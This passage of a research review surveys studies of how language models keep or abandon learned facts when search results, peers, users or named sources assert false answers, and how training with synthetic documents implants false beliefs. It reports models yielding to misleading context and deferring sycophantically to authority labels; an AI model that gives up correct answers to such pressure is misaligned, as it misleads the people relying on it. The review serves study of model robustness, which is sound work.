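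O'Neill and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a fact to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a short scenario, and contrasts with the common knowledge that the fact contradicts. The researchers asked the models new questions and graded each answer in two ways. Lenient grading accepted any answer that contained the fact, while strict grading required the right answer to the question asked, for example that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

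When models were trained on repeated statements, their lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict ones, so they could often recite a fact that they couldn't apply. When they were trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Extending the repeated training from 24 steps to 192 didn't consistently improve scores on questions that required the model to apply the fact, so on those questions more exposure didn't make up for a lack of variety.

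### Twenty facts in sequence

The same team then taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another and, after the last, asked about the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. A replication with new facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%.

These figures measure retention, which is how well a fact survives further training, but not resistance to contradiction, because the questions included no false claim. A model could retain a fact through extensive further training and still answer incorrectly the first time a search result contradicted it.

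The figures also don't show that varied wording makes a particular fact more durable. To test whether it does, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten later ones, and varied the teaching method separately for each stage. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after both stages.

| Training of the original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
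|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the method used for the fact itself made no clear difference. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this may be because many steps on one sentence change the weights more than the same number on varied examples, and larger changes cause more forgetting. Varied training may therefore help mainly by doing less damage to facts learned earlier.

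In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, but the fact's statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact learned later. A rival answer may have grown stronger while the correct one kept much of its strength, which would reduce the margin between them without erasing the fact.

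### Facts with well-known neighbours

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fact is harder to displace when the model also knows related facts. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time and paired each with an average of about eight questions about related facts, called neighbours. One target question is which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The answer is Marcelo Viana, so its neighbours would cover topics like the rest of his career.

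The researchers asked each target question 30 times and each neighbouring question 10 times. They combined the results into a neighbour-consistency score:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of correct answers to the target question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. The bracket with its exponent is a geometric mean, an average that low values pull down sharply. If a model always gets the target right and answers four neighbours correctly 100%, 90%, 90% and 50% of the time, its score is about 0.80. If it never answered one of the four correctly, its score would be zero, even if the other three were perfect. The score can therefore depend heavily on which neighbours the researchers chose.

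A model that consistently answers a question correctly can still get it wrong when given misleading context. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

A model can score thirty out of thirty, as in the shorter no-tool test, with very different margins between the right and wrong answers. If the attempts are independent, a model that answers correctly 99% of the time gets a perfect score about three times in four, and a model that does so 99.99% of the time nearly always gets one. A false claim that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 200 would make the first model usually answer wrongly but leave the second correct 98% of the time, so the collapse fits either explanation.

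A measure based on probabilities can show how close an answer is to changing. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the openings of 50,000 web passages and measured the probability of the exact continuation, with and without a retrieved document in front. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability passed a fixed threshold. Adding a document changed the status of passages near the threshold most often, and almost never changed the status of those far above or below the threshold. This is the expected pattern if distance from the threshold reflects how easily an answer changes, although the added documents did not contradict the passages.

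Xu and colleagues then tested four models on facts that each model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They compared two groups of these facts, the 35% with the lowest neighbour scores and the 35% with the highest, adding one piece of misleading text each time. The text came either from simulated peers or from a named kind of source, such as a blog or an academic paper.

| Model | Peers: low score | Peers: high score | Source: low score | Source: high score |
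|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Accuracy was 8 to 12 points higher for facts with well-known neighbours in every comparison. The losses were much smaller than in the pilot study, so the 33.8% is not typical of the effect of a single misleading text. The percentages leave out refusals, and Qwen3-30B Thinking declined to answer more often when the neighbour score was low. For that model, the table probably understates how much accuracy fell on facts with low neighbour scores.

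The comparison still relies on existing differences between facts. Facts with well-known neighbours probably also appeared more often in training, and in more wordings. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained a model on 100 facts that Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct mostly got wrong, using three methods. One, answer-based training, used many paraphrases of each fact in isolation. Another, knowledge-based training, used questions and answers drawn from supporting material about the fact.

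The paper's own method, Structure-Aware Training, started from the model that had learned the paraphrases. A frozen copy of this model answered each question with no text before it. A second copy received the same question after a passage, either about related matters or general background, and learned to give each possible answer the same probability as the frozen copy did. This trains the model to answer as though the passage were absent.

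| Training | No misleading text | Misleading peers | Misleading source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Knowledge-based | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Structure-Aware | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

The answer-based and Structure-Aware models do almost equally well without misleading text, so a no-tool test would rate their knowledge as about equal, yet the Structure-Aware model is far more resistant to such text. This added resistance may not come from firmer knowledge. Structure-Aware Training teaches the model to disregard text in front of the question, which could reduce the push without changing the margin. The method also adds another round of training on the same facts. Xu and colleagues warn that it could protect wrong answers from correction too, which would be expected if the model has learned to ignore context.

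The knowledge-based model is a closer test of related facts because it learned supporting material. Its accuracy under misleading text averaged 33.4%, compared with 30.9% for the model trained on paraphrases alone. It did better against peers but worse against sources, so supporting material by itself added little resistance overall.

### Implanted facts under challenge

In other experiments, researchers train a false claim into a model and then try to argue the model out of it. As in the Laika case, what the model learned in training conflicts with what it reads in the conversation, but here the false claim is the one it learned in training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, all treating the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B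 on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. The 24 claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer having rejected a move to a rival league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Models trained on a false claim usually kept to it even when a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. Models given the claim only in their instructions often abandoned it. Implanted claims that contradict basic science were less secure. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

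The debate was in one respect a harder test than a false search result, because for most of these claims the model had learned the truth before the falsehood, and this older knowledge supported the opponent's arguments. The weights contain little that would support a page saying Albert II orbited the Earth. Before the training, Slocum and colleagues also measured the probability the original model gave to each false claim in a multiple-choice question. This probability predicted how firmly the model would believe the claim after training, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. A model's existing knowledge therefore affects how hard it is to displace, though this experiment displaced it through further training.

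Slocum and colleagues also varied the amount and variety of the training text. Models usually began to side with a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but additional documents continued to help with claims that contradicted basic science. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but used more distinct prompts to write them, answers to direct questions changed little, but the models applied the claim much more in related reasoning. The main debate results come from models trained on all 40,000 documents, so they don't show how resistance to an opponent grows with the number of training documents.

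Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models can seem to hold a false claim equally firmly until someone disputes it. They trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They also trained a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. On questions about a claim's consequences and on rough numerical estimates that depended on it, the single model came close to the 25 specialised ones, except for claims about events after its original training. When a user asked whether the model was sure and said that authoritative sources disagreed, the specialised models kept to the claim more often than the single model did.

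This is evidence that a claim stored in the weights is more resistant to contradiction than one supplied in the prompt, but it doesn't compare weakly and strongly stored claims. The contradiction also came from a user, whose appeal to authority may have had its own effect.

### A puzzle world with known odds

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, controlled both how often a model saw something in training and how reliable that thing was. Their small models learned text puzzles in which the player must clear obstacles from a room. A locked chest, for instance, comes with a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so when the key fails, the player can't tell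 from the message whether it was bad luck or the world has changed.

An ideal player can calculate the probability that the lock has changed. If a fraction ν of chests have changed locks, then after k failures of the key that probability is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. When 5% of locks have changed, the probability that a given lock has changed is 5% before any attempt, 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. In odds, a changed lock starts at 1 to 19. The key always fails if the lock has changed and fails one time in five if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 19, then 25 to 19, then 125 to 19. In the margin-and-push formula, the margin is the initial 19 to 1 in favour of the normal lock, and the push is the factor of five from each failure.

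The researchers trained models with 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million games in which a scripted player switched tools with exactly the probability given by the formula. They varied the number of games containing each rule (90,000, 9,000 or 900) independently of how often the rule changed, then measured how each model divided its probability between the two tools. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, the models assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the formula. For a rule that changed 30% of the time, they assigned it 67% after one failure. The models therefore shifted to the hammer sooner when the rule was less reliable, as an ideal player would.

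How often a rule appeared had a different effect. Rules seen in only 900 games produced a flatter curve, so each new failure changed the model's choice less than it did for rules seen more often. If rare exposure simply made a rule weaker, each failure should have moved the model at least as far towards the hammer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues note that the flatter curve is the opposite of what earlier work on training data would suggest.

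One possible explanation is that a failed key is informative only to a model that predicts the key will work. A model that has barely learned the link between key and chest may also not have learned what a failure implies. Its choice would then be uncertain both before and after the failure. For the weak-learning explanation, this means that low exposure could reduce the push as well as the margin, so it could make a lost answer either more or less likely.

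One result in the same study fits the simple prediction. The researchers presented the puzzles in ordinary language to OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model trained on real text. Across the nine test rules, the more strongly the model initially favoured the usual tool, the less often it switched after one failure (rank correlation −0.97). It switched 95% of the time for weak rules and 74% for strong ones. Part of this difference existed before any failure, because the model was already less likely to choose the alternative for strong rules. Nobody set the strength of these rules in training, so frequency, reliability and related knowledge could all contribute.

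Further training with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, changed how the small models responded to the same evidence. The models earned a reward for leaving the room in time. For the reliable rule, the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, and after two failures it rose from 56% to 77%. But when the original games hardly ever showed a player switching at the right moment, the same training made switching even rarer. A model's reaction to contrary evidence thus depends on what it learned in training about switching, as well as on how well it learned the rule.

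Skew in the training data can have a similarly broad influence. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on 12,800 classes of items and varied how unevenly the classes appeared. When all classes were equally common, and therefore all fairly rare, the models learned to work out answers from examples in the prompt and stored almost nothing about particular classes in their weights. Greater skew had the opposite effect for the common classes, which the models stored in their weights instead of learning to work them out from the prompt. At an intermediate skew, where a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, the models did both well. The study measured which ability a model acquires, not which one prevails when they conflict, but it suggests that exposure can shape how much a model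 relies on context in general, as well as how firmly it holds single facts.

In the puzzles, which concern rules, a failed key is true evidence, and the player should switch after enough failures. The Laika case instead concerns a fact, and a search result that names Albert II is false, so a model that knows the answer should keep that answer.

Of these experiments, though, the puzzles present evidence most like a tool call does, because "nothing" is the environment's response to the model's own action. Slocum and colleagues also studied models that come across contradictory evidence on their own, which is closer to a web search than a debate is. But none of the results described here compares weakly and strongly trained facts under the same false tool return, so they don't show whether extra exposure would have kept the model answering "Laika", or whether it would have helped less against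 a search result than against the same sentence from a user.

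## How the false claim is worded and when it arrives

Researchers can also keep the facts the same and vary how believable the false claim is, whether it is a single sentence or a fluent passage, and whether it appears before or after the model gives its own answer. Even when the claim has the same source and arrives in the same part of the conversation, each of these changes can affect how often a model gives up a correct answer.

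### Believable, invented and unrelated answers

Besides confusable answers such as Albert II, Yang and colleagues tried two other kinds of false answer in their search test. Unrelated answers came from other questions in the set, so a search result might give "11" as the German chancellor, whereas the confusable answer to that question was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Invented answers were made-up names such as Teslan Fengrave or, for numbers and dates, extreme values such as 54543 in place of the year 1971.

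| False answer in the search results | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confusable with the true answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented name or extreme value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated, taken from another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |

All 14 models show the same order on both measures, but the gaps vary. Confusable values displaced 66.0% of GPT-5.4-mini's correct answers, and invented ones displaced 16.0%. For Gemini-3.7-flash, the rates were 21.3% and 17.7%.

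A model gives a plausible false answer a higher probability than an implausible one even before it reads the false claim. Replacing "Scholz" with "11" as the false answer therefore widens the margin by which the model initially favors the correct answer. It may also change how strongly the passage shifts the model toward the false answer, because a passage about a chancellor called 11 reads oddly. So any difference in results between the two versions is not purely an effect of presentation.

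Invented values displaced correct answers about four times as often as unrelated ones did. Starting odds alone don't explain this. A model has never seen the invented name Teslan Fengrave in training, so the name should have almost no chance of being its answer beforehand and should displace correct answers least often.

One likely reason is that an invented name is the right kind of answer. A chancellor has to be a person, so the model can reject the answer 11 even if it hasn't learned who holds the office. It has also learned nothing about Teslan Fengrave that would rule him out, and he could have taken office after its training ended. The experiments on world capitals suggested something similar, since models repeated the little-known Palikir more readily than Beijing.

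The editing may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues had a language model check that the invented names were plausible in context, but they assigned the unrelated values by a fixed rule. The published rates don't separate these causes. They also combine plausible invented names with absurd numbers, so the rate for names alone may be well above 36.9%. A cleaner test would use only names and compare invented people with real people unrelated to the question.

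Plausibility also mattered with the code executor, where a reversed sign made more difference than a larger error. When the altered result was within a factor of about 2 of the true one, ignoring sign, models gave up 33.5% of the answers they could work out alone. When it was off by a factor of about 2 to 101, they still gave up 22.7%. Among the smaller errors, they gave up 50.9% when the sign was right and 15.5% when it was wrong.

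A model can often tell what sign a result should have without doing the calculation, but judging its size takes at least a rough estimate. This suggests models mainly reject false results that fail an easy check, just as they reject a number given as a chancellor's name. Albert II would pass such a check because he was an animal and did fly on a rocket.

### A swapped name and a fluent passage

The text around a false answer can matter as much as the answer itself. Two well-known studies seemed to reach conflicting results on how readily models follow a text that contradicts their memory, and the surrounding text may explain why. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained a correct answer and replaced it with a different name. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a different answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata,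 2026) reports that models kept to memory about 47% of the time in the earlier study and followed the passage about 96% of the time in the later one. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), also lists the two studies among findings that appear to contradict each other.

Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that after a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still points to the original. Suppose "London" replaces "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland in a passage that still mentions the Vistula and the old town that Poles rebuilt after the war. Those details support Warsaw, and a passage written from the start to support London would leave them out.

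The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two studies that also used different models. Jeripity Venkata's own experiments use only single sentences and don't vary coherence. Fouilhé and colleagues provide a better test because they gave the same 31 models both a single sentence stating the false answer and a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. The passage made every model follow the false claim more often, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57).

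A passage is also longer than a sentence, so Fouilhé and colleagues tested length separately. They kept the single false sentence and inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this irrelevant text raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. Outside the Pythia family, it raised the share by 22.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Reasoning model but lowered it by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Length alone therefore can't explain why the fluent passage worked on all 31 models.

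Even in Pythia, the position of the filler mattered. When the text about plant cells came before the false sentence instead of after it, Pythia-2.8B gave false answers only 40.7% of the time. This is surprising because the false sentence was then right next to the question, where a model that favours recent text should rely on it most.

Repetition is a more likely explanation than length. A passage that elaborates on a claim may state it several times, and in Pythia a second copy of the false sentence raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97% at every model size. Adding more documents may work the same way. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. Repetition, and not only coherence, may therefore explain the effect of the fluent passages in the 31-model test.

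In small models, some of the effect doesn't depend on what the sentence claims. Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is" to "is not", so the prompt correctly said that London is not the capital of Poland. Pythia-160M still answered "London" about as often as before, which suggests it was largely repeating a name it had just seen. In Pythia-12B, the same change lowered the share of false answers by 42 percentage points.

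Confident wording may also make a model more likely to accept a false claim, though the evidence is mixed. According to Jeripity Venkata's review, assertive statements are more persuasive in controlled experiments, but in real documents assertiveness has almost no correlation with how much a model uses the text. Real documents differ in many other ways that could hide the effect, or assertiveness may matter mainly in the short, artificial sentences that most of these experiments use.

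### The wording of the question

The false claim can stay exactly the same while the question changes. Fouilhé and colleagues put the same false sentence about a capital in front of five different endings. One was a question followed by "A:" for the answer. The others were unfinished sentences for the model to complete:

- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
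- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

The choice of ending changed how often the models gave the true capital by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, which never gave the true capital in the question-and-answer form but gave it 95.0% of the time after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%, while the older GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points. The study's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which fits a narrower test on Pythia models alone.

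A possible explanation is that each ending suggests a different kind of text. A statement followed by a question and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the statement. "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows. Because the prompts lacked the usual chat format, the models' answers may have depended more on what normally comes next in that kind of text than on how reliable the source seemed.

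These results make it hard to describe a model as easy or hard to mislead in general. They also make it harder to measure how well a model has learned a fact. In Qwen3-14B, a test that used only the question-and-answer form would show false claims displacing every capital, whether well learned or not, while a test that used only "Of course" would show them displacing almost none.

### Answering before the contradiction arrives

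In an ordinary search, the false result arrives before the model has written any answer. Jeripity Venkata tested what happens when the model's own answer is already in the conversation. He took 450 questions from PopQA, a set largely about films, books and other creative works, and divided them into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, he put a false answer of the same type as the true one into a short assertive sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the real director was Gus Trikonis).

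Five models received the false sentence in three ways. In the simplest, it came directly before the question. In the second, the message first stated the model's earlier answer, then gave the false sentence and the question. In the third, the earlier answer appeared as a message from the model, and the user replied with the false sentence and asked again. This creates a *prior commitment*, because the model's answer is already in the conversation when the user contradicts it.

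The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two columns divide the results under prior commitment by page views.

| Model | Sentence alone | Told of its earlier answer | Prior commitment, all questions | Prior commitment, fewest page views | Prior commitment, most page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
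| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the false sentence came alone, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, even for the most viewed subjects. Only Llama 4 Maverick resisted clearly more often on those subjects. When the models had already committed to an answer, all five resisted more often on subjects with more page views, though the effect was weak in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%.

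Telling a model what it had answered did not always have the same effect as putting that answer in the model's own message. For GPT-5.5, the reminder made almost no difference, but the answer in its own message lowered its rate of accepting the false claim by about 14 points. Llama 4 Maverick resisted the claim about equally in both cases. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the closed commercial models treat "you said" as just another claim by the user.

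DeepSeek V3 shows the largest fall, but under prior commitment it gave neither its first answer nor the false one in 25.5% of its replies. If the published rate counts these replies as not following the sentence, as the figures suggest, the model kept its first answer only about a fifth of the time.

### What else changed with the order

The comparison between the sentence alone and prior commitment is flawed because the wording also differed. Under prior commitment, the user's message began with "New source disagrees," while the sentence alone came with no mention of a disagreement. The lower rates under prior commitment could therefore come from the model's earlier answer, the announcement of a conflict, or being asked the same question twice. The announcement could also have raised the rates, because a new source may sound like an update. A fair comparison would use the same words in every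 arrangement.

Another problem is that the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly when shown no false sentence. In many conversations, therefore, the model had "committed" to a wrong answer or had said it didn't know. These cases were probably more common for obscure subjects, so the effect of popularity under prior commitment may partly reflect whether the models knew the answer at all, rather than how firmly they knew it. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that his main analysis doesn't control for this.

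In the arrangement that only told the model what it had said, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence in 83.0% of cases when its first answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right. In the other four models, the difference was under five percentage points. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 93.2% of 234. These rates are far above the override rates for web search. This may be because a user who states something and immediately asks about it seems to want an answer based on the statement.

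The scoring may also have inflated some of these rates. The program searched each reply for the true or false name and had no category for replies that contained both. A reply that mentioned David Nutter only to correct the user could have counted as following the false sentence if the program checked for his name first.

The false answers also varied in believability, because a program drew them at random from answers of the same type. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named a director who died in 1963 as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008. A model that knows more about a subject can spot such mismatches more easily, which could make popular facts look more resistant. Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama 4 Maverick had resisted the sentence alone, some of which had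 absurd false answers. The effect of popularity in that model shrank but remained statistically significant.

### Telling the model which source to use

A simple instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the same study. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 100 of the questions, each with the same false sentence, under two sets of instructions. When he told them to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When he told them to answer from their own knowledge, the rates were much lower:

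- GPT-5.5: 6.1%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 7.6%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 11.8%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 50.6%
- DeepSeek V3: 70.8%

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence at least 96% of the time in every other arrangement, but it usually set the sentence aside when given the instruction. It therefore follows the text by default, not because it is unable to ignore it.

The instruction named a source, but it also warned that the document might contain errors and said not to use it. The experiment doesn't show which part mattered most. Popularity again made a difference when the models answered from their own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 11.8% of the false sentences about the least viewed subjects and none about the most viewed. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 55.9% and 27.3%.

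Results from *Task Matters* suggest that such instructions are less reliable than these numbers indicate. In that study, GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions that came with a passage and an instruction to ignore the passage and use its own belief. It chose the answer that matched its belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the passage supported an implausible alternative, and only 33.7% when the alternative was plausible. One example in the study is the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that a rolling boulder made them, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party.

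Several differences could explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than the closed models in the other study. GPT-5.2 was given a whole passage instead of one sentence. The questions also came from sets that accept more than one answer, so the plausible passages usually supported a real answer rather than a falsehood. The prompt instructed the model to list every correct choice if it found more than one, so choosing both its own answer and the passage's would presumably have counted as an error, even though the model had kept its own answer. The 33.7% therefore shows that a plausible passage can still influence a model instructed to ignore it, but it doesn't measure how often the passage displaced a fact the model knew.

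In the same study, wording the instruction more strongly did little to help Mistral-7B keep its own answer. Given a plausible contradicting passage, it did so in 18.5% of cases under a mild instruction, 15.3% under a neutral one and 23.1% under one that said it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use its own knowledge. Adding to the passage an explanation of why the alternative was right had a clearer effect, and Mistral-7B then kept its own answer less than 9% of the time under all three instructions. The effect wasn't only due to length, because repeating the plain passage to the same length drew models away from their own answers less.

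In their search test, Yang and colleagues mentioned the tool in the instructions but left the models to decide how far to rely on its results. The override rates therefore measure the models' default behaviour, and a different instruction could have produced quite different rates with the same facts and false results.

### When learning strength can make a difference

Jeripity Venkata concludes that how well a model has learned a fact matters mainly when the model's own answer is competing with the text. When a false sentence comes alone, the model's own answer isn't in the conversation, so the quality of the text determines which answer the model gives. An earlier answer from the model, or an instruction to use its own knowledge, makes the stored fact compete with the text.

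Other findings fit this idea. Liu and Roth report that Xie and colleagues found models readily followed a coherent passage when it was the only evidence, but favoured their own belief when they saw evidence on both sides. *Task Matters* describes a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues in which models were more likely to keep their original answer, even a wrong one, if it appeared anywhere in the text. In Yang and colleagues' search test, versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer gave up fewer correct answers than versions that don't. The override rate fell from 75.2% to 38.5% in the 30-billion-parameter model and from 66.4% to 44.1% in the 235-billion-parameter one. Reasoning may give a model a chance to recall the fact before it answers. But override did not fall for the sub-agent's summaries, and the reasoning models may differ in other ways.

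A simpler explanation for the popularity result, though, is that the model follows nearly every false sentence, which leaves little room for a difference between well-known and obscure facts. Under prior commitment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about eight times the odds of following the false sentence for the least viewed subjects as for the most viewed. If the same ratio applied when the sentence comes alone, and the model followed 99.9% of the false sentences about obscure subjects, it would follow 99.2% of those about famous ones. With 150 questions in each group, that difference would be too small to detect.

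The two models that followed the lone sentence least often on famous subjects allow a rough check of whether popularity matters more under prior commitment. For DeepSeek V3, the odds of following the sentence were 2.3 times as high for the least viewed subjects as for the most viewed when it came alone, and 2.4 times as high under prior commitment. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ratios were 6.9 and 4.7 (all calculated here from the published rates). The DeepSeek V3 ratios are imprecise because the model resisted only a few sentences. Still, neither model shows a clearly stronger effect of popularity under prior commitment. How well a model has learned a fact may therefore matter equally in both arrangements, but the effect may be visible only when the pressure is weak enough for the model to keep some of its correct answers.

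These two accounts have different implications for tool use. A model that searches immediately hasn't yet written "Laika" in the conversation, and Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the results it saw. If learning strength matters only when the correct answer is already in the context, better training on the fact might do little to protect it here. If the lone false sentence influences the model too strongly for differences in learning strength to show, firmer learning should still help whenever a search result has a weaker influence. Models kept many correct answers despite the false search results, so that test should show any effect of learning strength.

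## Who is said to stand behind the claim

A claim that Albert II was the first animal to orbit the Earth could come from a friend, a textbook or an unnamed source. The *source label*, the words that identify the source, contains no information about animals in space, but it can change how readily a model accepts the claim. When researchers change only the label, any change in the answers is a presentation effect. Such an effect can be reasonable, because textbooks are right more often than friends and deserve more weight.

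### When a model should give way

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a question with ten options. If the other nine share the remaining 10% equally, each has a probability of about 1.1%, so the odds of the model's answer against any one of them are 81 to 1. Then a source that gets such questions right 70% of the time names one of the nine.

If the source's option is correct, the source has a 70% chance of naming it. If the model's answer is correct, the source's 30% chance of error is split evenly among nine wrong options, so it has about a 3.3% chance of naming this one. The first chance is 21 times the second, so the odds favoring the model's answer over the source's option fall from 81 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1. The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 90% to about 74%.

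| Source is right | Factor in favour of the source's option | Odds of the model's answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 2.25 | 36 to 1 |
| 50% of the time | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| 70% of the time | 21 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 90% of the time | 81 | 1 to 1 |
| 95% of the time | 171 | 0.47 to 1 |

If p is the model's confidence and r is the source's accuracy, the general rule is

odds of the model's answer after the claim = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

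The number of options cancels out, so the model should use the answer from whichever is right more often, itself or the source. When both are right 90% of the time, there is no reason to prefer either answer.

The rule depends on some assumptions that often fail. The model's confidence has to be accurate, which GPT-4o's often wasn't in the *ClashEval* experiment. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. If half of the model's remaining 10% is on one wrong answer, its odds against that answer are only 18 to 1. A source with a 70% record would then narrowly justify a switch to that answer if its mistakes were spread evenly. If half of the source's mistakes were that same answer, the odds against it would still be 3.9 to 1, as before.

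Several sources count as separate evidence only if they make their mistakes independently, so a source that copied another adds nothing. If two independent sources are each right 70% of the time and name the same option, each multiplies that option's odds by 21. Together they multiply its odds by 441, which is enough to outweigh the 81 to 1 odds against it.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that we should judge a model's change of answer by the evidence it had at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. A model that is 90% sure and consults a tool it correctly believes to be 95% accurate should accept the tool's answer every time they disagree. When the tool is wrong, the model loses a correct answer without making an error of judgment. A high override rate is therefore evidence of excessive deference only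 if the tool appeared less reliable than the model.

### A friend, a textbook and a verified source

Shapira and colleagues tested how source labels affect four frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They used the questions each model answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They then added a sentence to each question endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work such as a textbook, or several independent sources.

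The models sometimes adopted the wrong option with every kind of source. They did so far more often when it came from an expert, another credible source or a lookup tool than when the user said they believed it. The user had more influence than a friend or stranger, although none of them offered any support for the claim.

In a separate test, the sentence gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. The models followed the source more often as this figure rose, as they should. It is harder to tell how many of the changes were mistakes. A source that is right 20% of the time does better than a random guess among ten options, so it deserves a little weight, but it should change a model's answer only if the model is less than 20% sure of it. The selection required only that the model's preferred answer was correct, and with ten options a model can prefer an answer with fairly low confidence,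 so some of the correct answers the models gave up may have been weakly held.

The wording of an endorsement can make a large difference. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave Gemma-4-26B trivia questions with two possible answers and varied a note endorsing the wrong one. Without an endorsement, the model was wrong 10% of the time. The error rate was about 13% when the note began "One source suggests", 21% when it began "It is strongly suggested", and about two thirds when it attributed the answer to "the verified source". The weaker notes also named the correct answer to reject it, which may have helped the model keep it. Even so, weak learning can't easily explain the jump from 21% to two thirds, because the questions and false answers stayed the same.

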